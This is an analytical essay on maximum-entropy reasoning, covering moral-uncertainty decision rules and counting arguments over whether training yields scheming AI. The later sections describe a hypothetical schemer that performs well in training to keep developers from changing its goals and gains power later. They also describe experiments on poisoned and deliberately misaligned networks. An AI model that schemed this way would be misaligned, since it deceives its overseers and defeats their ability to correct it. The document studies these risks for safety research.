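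A prior can instead weight each goal by 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits needed to describe it. Suppose the agent wants to reach one particular end state. If a language describes the left state in 1 bit ("left") and the others in 2 bits each ("right, top" and "right, bottom"), the agent goes right with probability ½. Splitting the top state in two adds a bit to each half's description, so the probability stays at ½. But a language with equally long names for all three end states gives ⅔ again, so the probability now depends on the choice of language instead of the choice of list.

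Minimising worst-case regret is another option, and it requires no prior. Turner's thesis describes a related aim for agents that designers can correct, namely low regret over the whole process as measured by the correct reward function. Suppose an agent must choose between a left door with one end state and a right door with two. It then learns the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and picks an end state behind its door. With the uniform prior, it expects ½ on the left and ⅔ on the right, so it always goes right and risks a regret of 1. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected regret to ½. Splitting end states doesn't change this answer, but changing the range of possible rewards does. If the left end state can't be worth more than 0.5, the agent should go right with probability ⅔.

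In the off-switch game, this rule favours deference without any prior over goals. Suppose U is either 10 or −10. Waiting for a human who errs with probability e has an expected regret of 10e in both cases, while choosing at random between acting and switching off has a regret of 5. The rule therefore chooses waiting whenever the human is right more than half the time. However, it ignores the robot's own estimate of how likely the action is to be good. If that probability is 99.9% and the human errs 40% of the time, the rule still chooses waiting, although acting at once is worth 9.98 on average and waiting only 5.99.

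## Uncertainty between moral theories

Priors over reward functions describe what a person might want or what an agent might pursue. An AI system that knew exactly what everyone wanted could still be uncertain about what is morally right, for example how much animals or future generations matter. In August 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed an approach called maximum entropy morality, in which such a system should treat this question as open and use the maximum-entropy rule to reason about it. The proposal runs into problems that philosophers have studied under the name of moral uncertainty.

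### Maximum entropy morality

Millidge rejects two familiar aims for alignment. An AI that obeys a particular person or institution would give them almost unlimited power. An AI that pursues a fixed idea of the good would require its designers to settle moral philosophy within a few years, and a mistake could be permanent. Millidge would have designers preserve the conditions in which people can go on improving their moral views. The proposal has three parts:

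1. The AI keeps a probability distribution over many value systems, as spread out as present moral knowledge allows.
2. When new moral evidence arrives, the AI adopts the distribution that fits the evidence and has the smallest relative entropy with respect to the old one.
3. A fixed "constitutional envelope" limits what the AI may do, whatever the distribution. It forbids closing off options irreversibly without extremely good reason, guarantees rights and a minimum of welfare to everyone who already matters morally, and protects diversity, human oversight and independent moral thinking.

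Within those limits, the AI would weight an action's value under each theory by that theory's probability, and would be extra cautious about losses and irreversible steps.

Millidge applies entropy only to the AI's beliefs and does not regard it as good in itself, so the AI has no reason to prefer a disordered world or to stay uncertain once it has the evidence. Its distribution might eventually narrow to one theory or stay broad forever. Millidge acknowledges that entropy needs a base measure and suggests using the current distribution over moral views.

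This design guards well against early certainty. Under Bayes's theorem, no evidence can raise the probability of a theory that starts at zero, but a theory that starts at one in 1,000 rises to about one half after evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Naming the base measure also lets critics examine the moral starting point, which nobody writes down when an AI is trained on people's ratings.

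### Counting theories

Millidge concedes that the space of moral theories is undefined. The set of all possible moral theories is unworkable, and so is the set of all functions that assign a value to every possible state of the world. Millidge expects a real AI to have only a vague sense of its moral uncertainty. But entropy is defined only over some set of possibilities, and the choice of set affects what the AI does.

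Suppose an act is worth +3 on one theory and −2 on another, and doing nothing is worth 0 on both. Someone then notices that either theory comes in two variants, which assign this act the same value.

| Theories listed | Probabilities | Expected value of the act |
|---|---|---|
| First, second | ½, ½ | +0.50 |
| First, two variants of the second | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −0.33 |
| Two variants of the first, second | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | +1.33 |
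| First, two variants of the second | ½, ¼, ¼ | +0.50 |

The AI should perform the act in the first row but refuse it in the second, although nobody has learned anything about the act. This is another case of representation dependence. The last row avoids it because the second theory's probability is divided between its variants. An AI that always divides probability this way, and uses its current beliefs as the base measure, will not change its mind just because it has noticed a new distinction. But if it set its first probabilities by counting theories, its later probabilities will still depend on that count.

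Millidge recognises that near-copies can multiply a theory's weight, and suggests discounting theories that resemble one another. Bobu and colleagues' formula for near-identical paths would give each variant a weight of 1/(1 + s), where s is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The act would then be worthwhile only if s is above ⅓. But the right value of s is hard to determine. For example, one form of utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much total well-being as possible, counts only humans, while another counts all sentient animals. The two agree about every choice that affects only people, but may disagree completely about an experiment on rats.

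The same problem affects My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory one has the highest credence (degree of belief) in. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If this person divides utilitarianism into ten equally plausible variants, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite.

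Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), who defend the rule in *In defence of my favourite theory*, count two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that this test divides moral views so finely that almost every theory gets very little credence. Their example is someone who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and is 98% sure that worse-off people deserve extra weight, but is unsure exactly how much. Her 98% is spread over 98 versions of that view, which differ only in rare cases. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and under the rule she must follow it even when she is 98% sure that it is wrong.

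### Comparing what is at stake

Expected value also requires the theories to share a scale. Multiplying all the second theory's values by 10 doesn't change that theory's ranking of acts, but lowers the expected value of the act in the example from +0.5 to −8.5.

Agreement between theories doesn't necessarily fix a common scale for comparing their units of value. Utilitarians and prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, agree that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that prioritarian value is the square root of the years a person lives, and that a drug would give each person nine more years. One unit of prioritarian value then corresponds to 9 utilitarian units if the people are aged 16, but about 16.5 if they are aged 64.

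Millidge suggests giving every theory the same finite total of value to spread over the possible states of the world. This favours extreme theories. Suppose there are 1,000 states and each theory has a total value of 1. A theory that assigns value to only one state gives it 1, while a theory that spreads its value evenly over 500 states gives each 0.002. Even if the first theory has a probability of 1% and the second 99%, bringing about the first theory's state is worth about five times as much as bringing about one of the second theory's 500. Millidge recognises the danger of such "fanatical" theories and suggests penalising theories that are complicated or that concentrate their value on few states, but either penalty would be a further choice about the prior.

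To give equally credible theories equal influence when they share no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation, which divides each theory's values by their standard deviation across the options. The standard deviation measures how far a theory is from valuing all options equally, in which case it would have no influence on the decision. The philosopher Ted Lockhart had instead proposed equalising the gap between the best and worst options. Under his rule, someone with 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong might have to accept that a lie is as bad under that theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is under a form of utilitarianism.

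MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest calculating the standard deviation using only the options at hand. With two options, this removes all information about stakes, because the options are two standard deviations apart on every theory that isn't indifferent between them. Only the credences then count, and if they are equal, the act's +3 on the first theory and −2 on the second cancel. A third option can break the tie even if nobody would choose it. If it is worth −3 on the first theory and 0 on the second, it widens the spread of the first theory's values, and the normalised expected value of the act falls to −0.45. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that one can avoid this by ignoring any option that is worse than another on some theory and better on none.

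Standard deviations also change if someone counts one option as two, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right. MacAskill and colleagues solve this with a base measure over options, which gives each option a size that is split among its variants. They can't see how to use a measure to solve the corresponding problem for theories, which a maximum-entropy prior raises.

They also think many theories do have a common scale. For example, two forms of utilitarianism that disagree only about animals place the same value on saving a human life. On their account, for every positive number k there is a distinct version of a theory on which everything matters k times as much. Comparing stakes then means deciding how to spread credence over k. Maximum entropy gives no answer here without a further constraint, such as the average of k, and that average is the exchange rate one was trying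 to find.

Even when moral theories share a common scale, an extreme theory can dominate the decision. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Suppose the lie is worth +10 on the theory he finds most plausible and −2,000 on another. He should then refuse to lie if his credence in the second theory is above 0.5%. If lying is infinitely bad on the second theory, any credence above zero is enough. But Doug should also have some credence that letting the ten people die is infinitely bad, so expected value cannot guide him. MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinite stakes cause the same problem when people are uncertain about facts, and they deny that people should give extreme theories a credence of zero. They are right, but maximising entropy makes the problem worse. If an extreme theory is one of 100 on the list and no constraint counts against it,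 it gets a probability of 1%, which is more than enough to stop Doug from lying.

### Rules that need no common scale

Newberry and Ord illustrate several decision rules with the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrate welfare matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, including clams, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong.

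| Rule | Dinner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the favourite theory | Pork pie | It is the only permissible choice on the 40% theory |
| Choose what is most likely to be permissible | Linguine with clams | It is permissible on theories with 50% of her credence |
| Moral parliament | Probably lentil curry | No theory makes it a serious wrong |

If Kira had equal credence in all four theories, she would have no favourite theory, and the linguine and the curry would be equally likely to be permissible.

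My Favourite Theory ignores how much is at stake. Gustafsson and Torpman argued that it at least prescribes consistent choices over time, but in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that it can prescribe a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices.

The moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006, gives each theory delegates in proportion to its credence. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates negotiate as if a lottery weighted by votes will decide the outcome, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to compromise. A theory gets no extra delegates for treating every decision as momentous, which limits the influence of extreme theories. Splitting a theory into two variants changes nothing if they share its delegates, but an AI that gave every theory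 equal credence would give the two variants twice as many delegates as an unsplit theory. The parliament can also choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea of negotiation precise with a rule from bargaining theory. Let pᵢ be the credence in theory i, uᵢ an option's value on that theory, and dᵢ its "disagreement point", the value the theory assigns to a failure to agree. The rule chooses the option that maximises

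Σ pᵢ log(uᵢ − dᵢ).

Millidge suggests a similar formula, expected logarithmic utility, to be more careful about losses. It also removes the need for a common scale, because multiplying one theory's values by a constant adds the same amount to every option's score.

But the result now depends on the zero point. Suppose two theories are equally credible. One option gains 1 unit on the first theory and 9 on the second, and another gains 4 on each. The rule picks the second option, because 4 × 4 is more than 1 × 9. If both disagreement points were 10 units lower, it would pick the first, because 11 × 19 is more than 14 × 14. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if theories failed to agree.

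The bargaining rule's answer also depends on how one groups decisions. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories, which disagree about which decision is far more important. If she applies the rule to each decision separately, she should toss a coin both times, and the average result is worth 0 on both theories. If she treats them as a single decision, she can follow each theory on the decision it ranks as more important, and the result is worth 9 on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value.

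Bargaining suits one of Millidge's aims better than maximising expected value does. Millidge wants value systems to flourish in proportion to the evidence for them, and spreading credence across theories doesn't achieve that on its own. Suppose two theories favour different causes, the stakes are equal, and the good done on each theory is proportional to the money spent on its cause. With credences of 51% and 49%, maximising expected value gives all the money to the first cause. The logarithmic bargaining rule instead maximises p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x), where p is the credence in the first theory and x is its cause's share of the money. The solution is x = p, so the first cause gets 51%.

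Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in something like this way. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a form of bargaining in which each theory starts with resources in proportion to its credence. Dividing resources this way makes the list of theories matter even more. If an AI split the second theory into two and gave all three equal credence, the share for the first theory's cause would fall from a half to a third.

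### Moral evidence as a constraint

Jaynes allowed only testable information as a constraint. Millidge's examples of moral data include stated preferences, expressions of suffering, thought experiments, past changes in ethics and research on consciousness. Suppose most people who hear about a runaway train think it would be wrong to push a man in front of it to save five others. That reaction isn't testable, because no one can check a distribution over moral theories against it. A programmer could turn it into a testable constraint by requiring that theories forbidding the push have a total probability of at least 0.8. But the programmer would have to choose the 0.8 by judging how strongly the reaction supports those theories, which is the hard part.

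Millidge also allows ordinary Bayesian updating, in which theories gain or lose probability according to how well they predicted the data. Minimising relative entropy then gives the same answer as Bayes's theorem, so it adds nothing. It is also unclear what moral theories predict. Utilitarianism implies that one should push the man if that produces the most well-being, but not how people will react to the story. Predicting their reaction also requires an account of how moral intuitions relate to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, the reaction is equally likely on every theory and should not change any theory's probability. Millidge deliberately takes no position on such questions.

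Evidence that bears on only some theories raises the Judy Benjamin problem, in which a lost soldier receives a message about only half of the map. Suppose an AI gives a probability of ¼ to each of four theories. Two are consequentialist (they judge acts by their results) and differ over whether animals count. The other two are based on duties. The AI then learns that, if consequentialism is right, the version that counts animals is three times as likely as the other. Minimising relative entropy lowers the total probability of consequentialism from 0.5 to 0.467, and would lower it by the same amount if the odds were reversed. Evidence favouring either side of a debate among consequentialists about animals would therefore make the AI more confident in the duty-based theories.

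The usual defences of maximum entropy give little support here. The worst-case defence concerns forecasts that someone can score by log loss, but nobody can score the AI's forecast because nobody will ever observe which moral theory is true. The counting defence requires a process that generates theories at random. The consistency defence fits better, because it concerns how to revise beliefs without assuming more than the evidence shows. MacAskill and colleagues appeal to a similar idea, "epistemic conservatism", when they recommend changing one's moral beliefs as little as possible to accommodate a new argument. This advice is sensible, but following it does not require measuring change by relative entropy.

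### What the fixed constraints decide

Millidge wants the AI to be cautious, but spreading probability over moral theories does not make it cautious. Suppose a change to society would be worth +100 according to theories with a total probability of 51%, and −100 according to the rest because of the suffering it causes. Its expected value is +2, so an AI that maximised expected value would make the change. Millidge considers such gambles a poor choice, which is one reason for the extra caution about losses and for the constitution.

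The constitution forbids the most dangerous actions whatever probabilities an AI assigns to moral theories. For example, it forbids converting all reachable matter into devices that feel pleasure, because this would be irreversible and would kill everyone alive. It also forbids reducing most people to bare subsistence. A designer could therefore adopt the constitution without the maximum-entropy rule and keep most of the protection.

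The distribution matters for choices that the constitution leaves open, such as how to divide a budget between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare. The answer then depends on the list of theories, the scale and the decision rule.

The constitution is meant to be largely exempt from revision by new evidence, unlike the AI's other moral beliefs. Millidge accepts that it has substantive moral content, but hopes that people with very different values can agree on it because its moral content is so limited. Its parts can still conflict. For example, Millidge wants a large majority to be able to return the world to an earlier state, but that might mean killing beings created since then, who would have a right not to be killed.

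The constitution can also settle questions that moral theories disagree on. Millidge would extend the right not to be killed to all existing "moral patients", beings whose interests matter morally. If pigs and clams are moral patients, the constitution rules out Kira's pork pie and her linguine, however confident she is that only human welfare matters. It permits all three dinners if only people are moral patients. Whoever writes the list of moral patients therefore decides much of what Kira was uncertain about.

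## Counting arguments about the goals AI systems will have

Millidge would use a spread-out distribution to decide how an AI system should reason. Other researchers use one to predict which goals a system will have after training. Developers can see whether a system does well in training, but many different goals could lead it to do well. These researchers argue that if most of those goals are bad, training will probably produce a bad one.

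### The argument for scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines this argument for one kind of bad outcome, which is that training produces a schemer. A schemer is a system that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for instance because good performance stops its developers from changing its goals. It has to understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the episode, the period over which training rewards it.

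Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during each episode. A system could score well without scheming if it wants the coins, something that almost always goes with getting them, or the reward itself. These are all fairly specific goals. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, and collect coins only until it is free to pursue that goal. In this sense there are more schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

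The counting argument assumes that a system could protect its goals by scheming. If training kept changing those goals however well the system performed, most long-term goals would give it no reason to scheme. Carlsmith thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of the counting argument. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level and was trained by standard methods.

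### The strict and hazy versions

The strict version moves directly from the number of schemers to the probability of getting one. Like the counting defence of maximum entropy, it therefore requires a process that makes the counted items equally likely, and nobody has shown that training does this. Carlsmith also notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure over goals rather than a count.

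Carlsmith's main worry about counting arguments is that training may favour or disfavour schemers as a class. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 83% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Similarly, training could select against all schemers, however many possible goals would lead to scheming, if the extra reasoning they have to do about how to gain power slows them down or causes mistakes.

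Training could easily overcome even an enormous majority of scheming goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset this, and training a large model may take more than a million. But the steps help only if schemers score worse than other models, because rewards can't be used to remove schemers that score just as well.

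Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial probability. The number of goals still matters in this version. For example, Carlsmith doesn't take seriously the possibility that a system does well in training because it wants its developers to get a raise, since so few goals would lead to it. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal". It can justify treating scheming as a serious hypothesis, but Carlsmith's 25% estimate has to come from judgement.

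### The overfitting parallel

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion about overfitting, where a neural network fits its training examples but fails on new ones.

| Scheming | Overfitting |
|---|---|
| Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to score well | Networks need to compute fairly specific functions to generalise |
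| Schemers can have almost any long-term goal | Networks that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs |
| So more of the systems that score well are schemers | So more of the networks that fit the data overfit |
| So training will probably produce a schemer | So training will probably produce a network that overfits |

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992 problems. A function picked at random from these has roughly a 1 in 10^185,000,000 chance of getting most of the other sums right. Yet trained networks do generalise to new sums. The count also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions, but they usually generalise better.

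Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why they usually generalize well. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained "poisoned" networks to fit the training data and fail on other data. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, while ordinary training on the same task produced a network that was 98.5% accurate.

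The parallel refutes the strict argument if that argument treats all functions that fit the data as equally likely. It is weaker evidence about whether training produces schemers. Networks generalise to new examples that resemble the training data, but a schemer would too, because it would keep performing well until it had an opportunity to gain power. Training clearly favours some functions over others, but good test scores don't show whether the favoured ones include schemers.

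Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails in the same way. Researchers could once have argued that overfitting deserved substantial probability because there were many ways to overfit, and they would have been wrong. A defender can answer that this was reasonable to believe before anyone had the evidence, and that people who know equally little about scheming need some initial estimate. That is a fair defence of giving scheming some initial probability. But counting would have led to the wrong prediction about overfitting with the same training methods, which is a reason to rely on it less when predicting what those methods produce.

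### Are goals the right things to count?

Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference itself, citing Bertrand's paradox and the cube factory. The principle works for coins and dice because people make them to be fair. Even then, it doesn't hold for every way of describing a die's outcomes. If a die were equally likely to come to rest in any orientation, it would often end up balanced on a corner.

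The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others, so that if X causes Y, probabilities for Y are derived from probabilities for X. This would favour counting goals over counting behaviours if an AI system stored its goal in a separate component that directed everything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such systems, because training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling one from reusable parts. They regard goals as a way of summarising behaviour, which would make behaviour more basic than goals.

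They add that even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any general way. In their example, a hospital's planning system generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searched through far more plans, it would probably find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a clever scheme for avoiding lawsuits.

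They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. An estimate that low needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers, not just a refutation of an argument for scheming. They briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. One commenter on their essay replies that the question is about powerful systems, which by assumption have already learned to plan and deceive.

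Another defence of counting, also in the comments, is that the choice of description doesn't matter much because most goals differ from human values under every measure that seems reasonable. If so, the paradoxes of indifference matter much less, since the answers would differ but all be pessimistic. However, the claim that almost every description makes friendly goals rare is itself a count of descriptions, and it needs a reason to give them similar weight. The same reasoning would also imply that language models rarely write grammatical English, which is extremely rare under any neutral description of the possible strings of letters. They write it nearly all the time because their training was not neutral. The defence does establish that friendly goals would be unlikely without a process that selects for them.

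### Counting parameter settings

Training adjusts a network's parameters rather than picking a function or a goal from a list, and many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network has 20 parameters that can each be 0 or 1. If a simple behaviour requires specific values for five of them, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce it, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for a more complicated behaviour that requires specific values for ten. Counting settings therefore favours simple behaviours, which helps explain why networks generalise, so the overfitting parallel doesn't refute this kind of count.

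Some defenders of the counting argument say they always meant to weight goals by simplicity. The number of goals then matters much less, because each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its weight. If the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify and each scheming goal takes 40, 1,024 scheming goals together weigh as much as the intended one. If scheming requires another 20 bits of machinery, the number rises to about a billion. If the intended goal is more complicated than the scheming goals, a single scheming goal could outweigh it. Nobody knows these numbers for a real network, and working them out would require a far better theory of how networks generalise than anyone has.

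The quantity that would replace the count is the probability that training ends in each kind of behaviour. In the simplest model of training, the probability of ending with parameters θ is

p(θ) ∝ ρ(θ) exp(−L(θ)),

where ρ is the distribution from which developers draw the initial parameters and L is the training loss, which measures how badly the network fits the data. This is the maximum-entropy formula with ρ as the base measure. Unlike a list of goals, ρ describes a known process. But the formula may not describe training. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think it is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that training reaches each region of good solutions with a probability proportional to the region's volume under ρ.

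Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested whether volume predicts generalisation. They used small image classifiers whose parameters could each take only two values, and estimated how many settings fitted all the training images and reached each level of accuracy on new ones. They then compared the most common level with the result of gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. These are the results for their basic network:

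| Training images | Handwritten digits: typical setting | Handwritten digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical setting | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With ten types of image, a function picked at random from those that fit the training data would be right about 10% of the time on new images. Counting parameter settings instead of functions gives a much better prediction, but it still underestimates the accuracy that gradient descent achieves. The gap generally narrowed with more training data, though for a deeper network it grew as the training set went from 300 to 600 digits.

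Volume can also be a poor guide to how a trained network will generalise. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified kind of network that reconstructs a matrix from partial measurements. The paper proves that as the network gets wider, a random setting of its weights that fits the data becomes no better on new data than one chosen without looking at the data. Gradient descent, however, is known to generalise well in such problems. As the network gets deeper, random settings that fit the data come to generalise perfectly.

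Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that good solutions can occupy less volume than bad ones. Networks trained on a full image dataset also fitted a small subset of it, and were much more accurate on new images than networks trained only on that subset. But when measured on the subset alone, the better networks occupied much smaller regions. Adding data shrank the regions around the worse solutions faster than those around the better ones, which made the better ones easier to find. More data may not make friendly goals easier to find in the same way, because a schemer that behaves well on every training example would also fit the extra data.

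### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose developed a way to estimate what they call local volume, the probability that randomly drawn initial parameters would land in a region around a trained network where behaviour is almost the same as that network's. They move away from the network's parameters in random directions and measure how far they can go before the average relative entropy between the old and new outputs reaches 0.01 nats. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000.

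How likely a behaviour is to emerge from training depends on the ratio between its volume and those of the alternatives, since a behaviour with a tiny probability may be no less probable than any specific alternative. This ratio is very hard to estimate. With 31 million parameters, a 1% error in all the distances changes the volume by a factor of about 10^134,000. An error that large would hide the hypothetical ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals to one, which is only about 10³⁰, unless the errors in the two volume estimates almost cancelled. Scherlis and Belrose found that the simplest method usually gives volumes millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improved it by sampling more often in directions where the behaviour changes slowly, but they don't know how close the new estimates are to the true volumes.

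A poisoned image classifier had a detectably smaller local volume than a normal one, even when measured on data where the two behaved alike. This fits the idea that networks that generalise badly need more precisely tuned parameters. Scherlis and Belrose hoped that similar measurements might eventually reveal scheming, which could also require extra machinery.

Their organisation, EleutherAI, later tested this hope on language models deliberately trained to be misaligned. When the experimenters added noise to the parameters, the misaligned models' behaviour changed slightly less on average than the aligned models' did, the opposite of what they expected, and the measure was mediocre at telling the two apart. Using small local volumes to identify inputs that triggered anomalous behaviour did worse than guessing. In another study, EleutherAI found that networks with similar local volumes could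 learn quite differently. The group has no current plans to continue this research.

Even an accurate measurement would not answer the main question, because it covers only the region reachable in a straight line from a single trained network. To compare schemers with non-schemers, researchers would have to recognise schemers and then add up all the regions that contain each type.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives counting a smaller role. It combines selection, in which motives gain influence if they lead to behaviour that training rewards, with several kinds of prior. The number of possible long-term goals favours schemers over systems that simply want reward. A prior towards faster reasoning favours the reward-seekers, because they don't have to work out how reward serves some further goal. Current models also stay fairly close to the behaviour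 they learned from human text, even after reinforcement learning. Developers can change some of these influences. For example, Carlsmith suggests that more time pressure in training could put schemers at a greater disadvantage. But neither work shows how to determine how much weight the number of possible goals should get.
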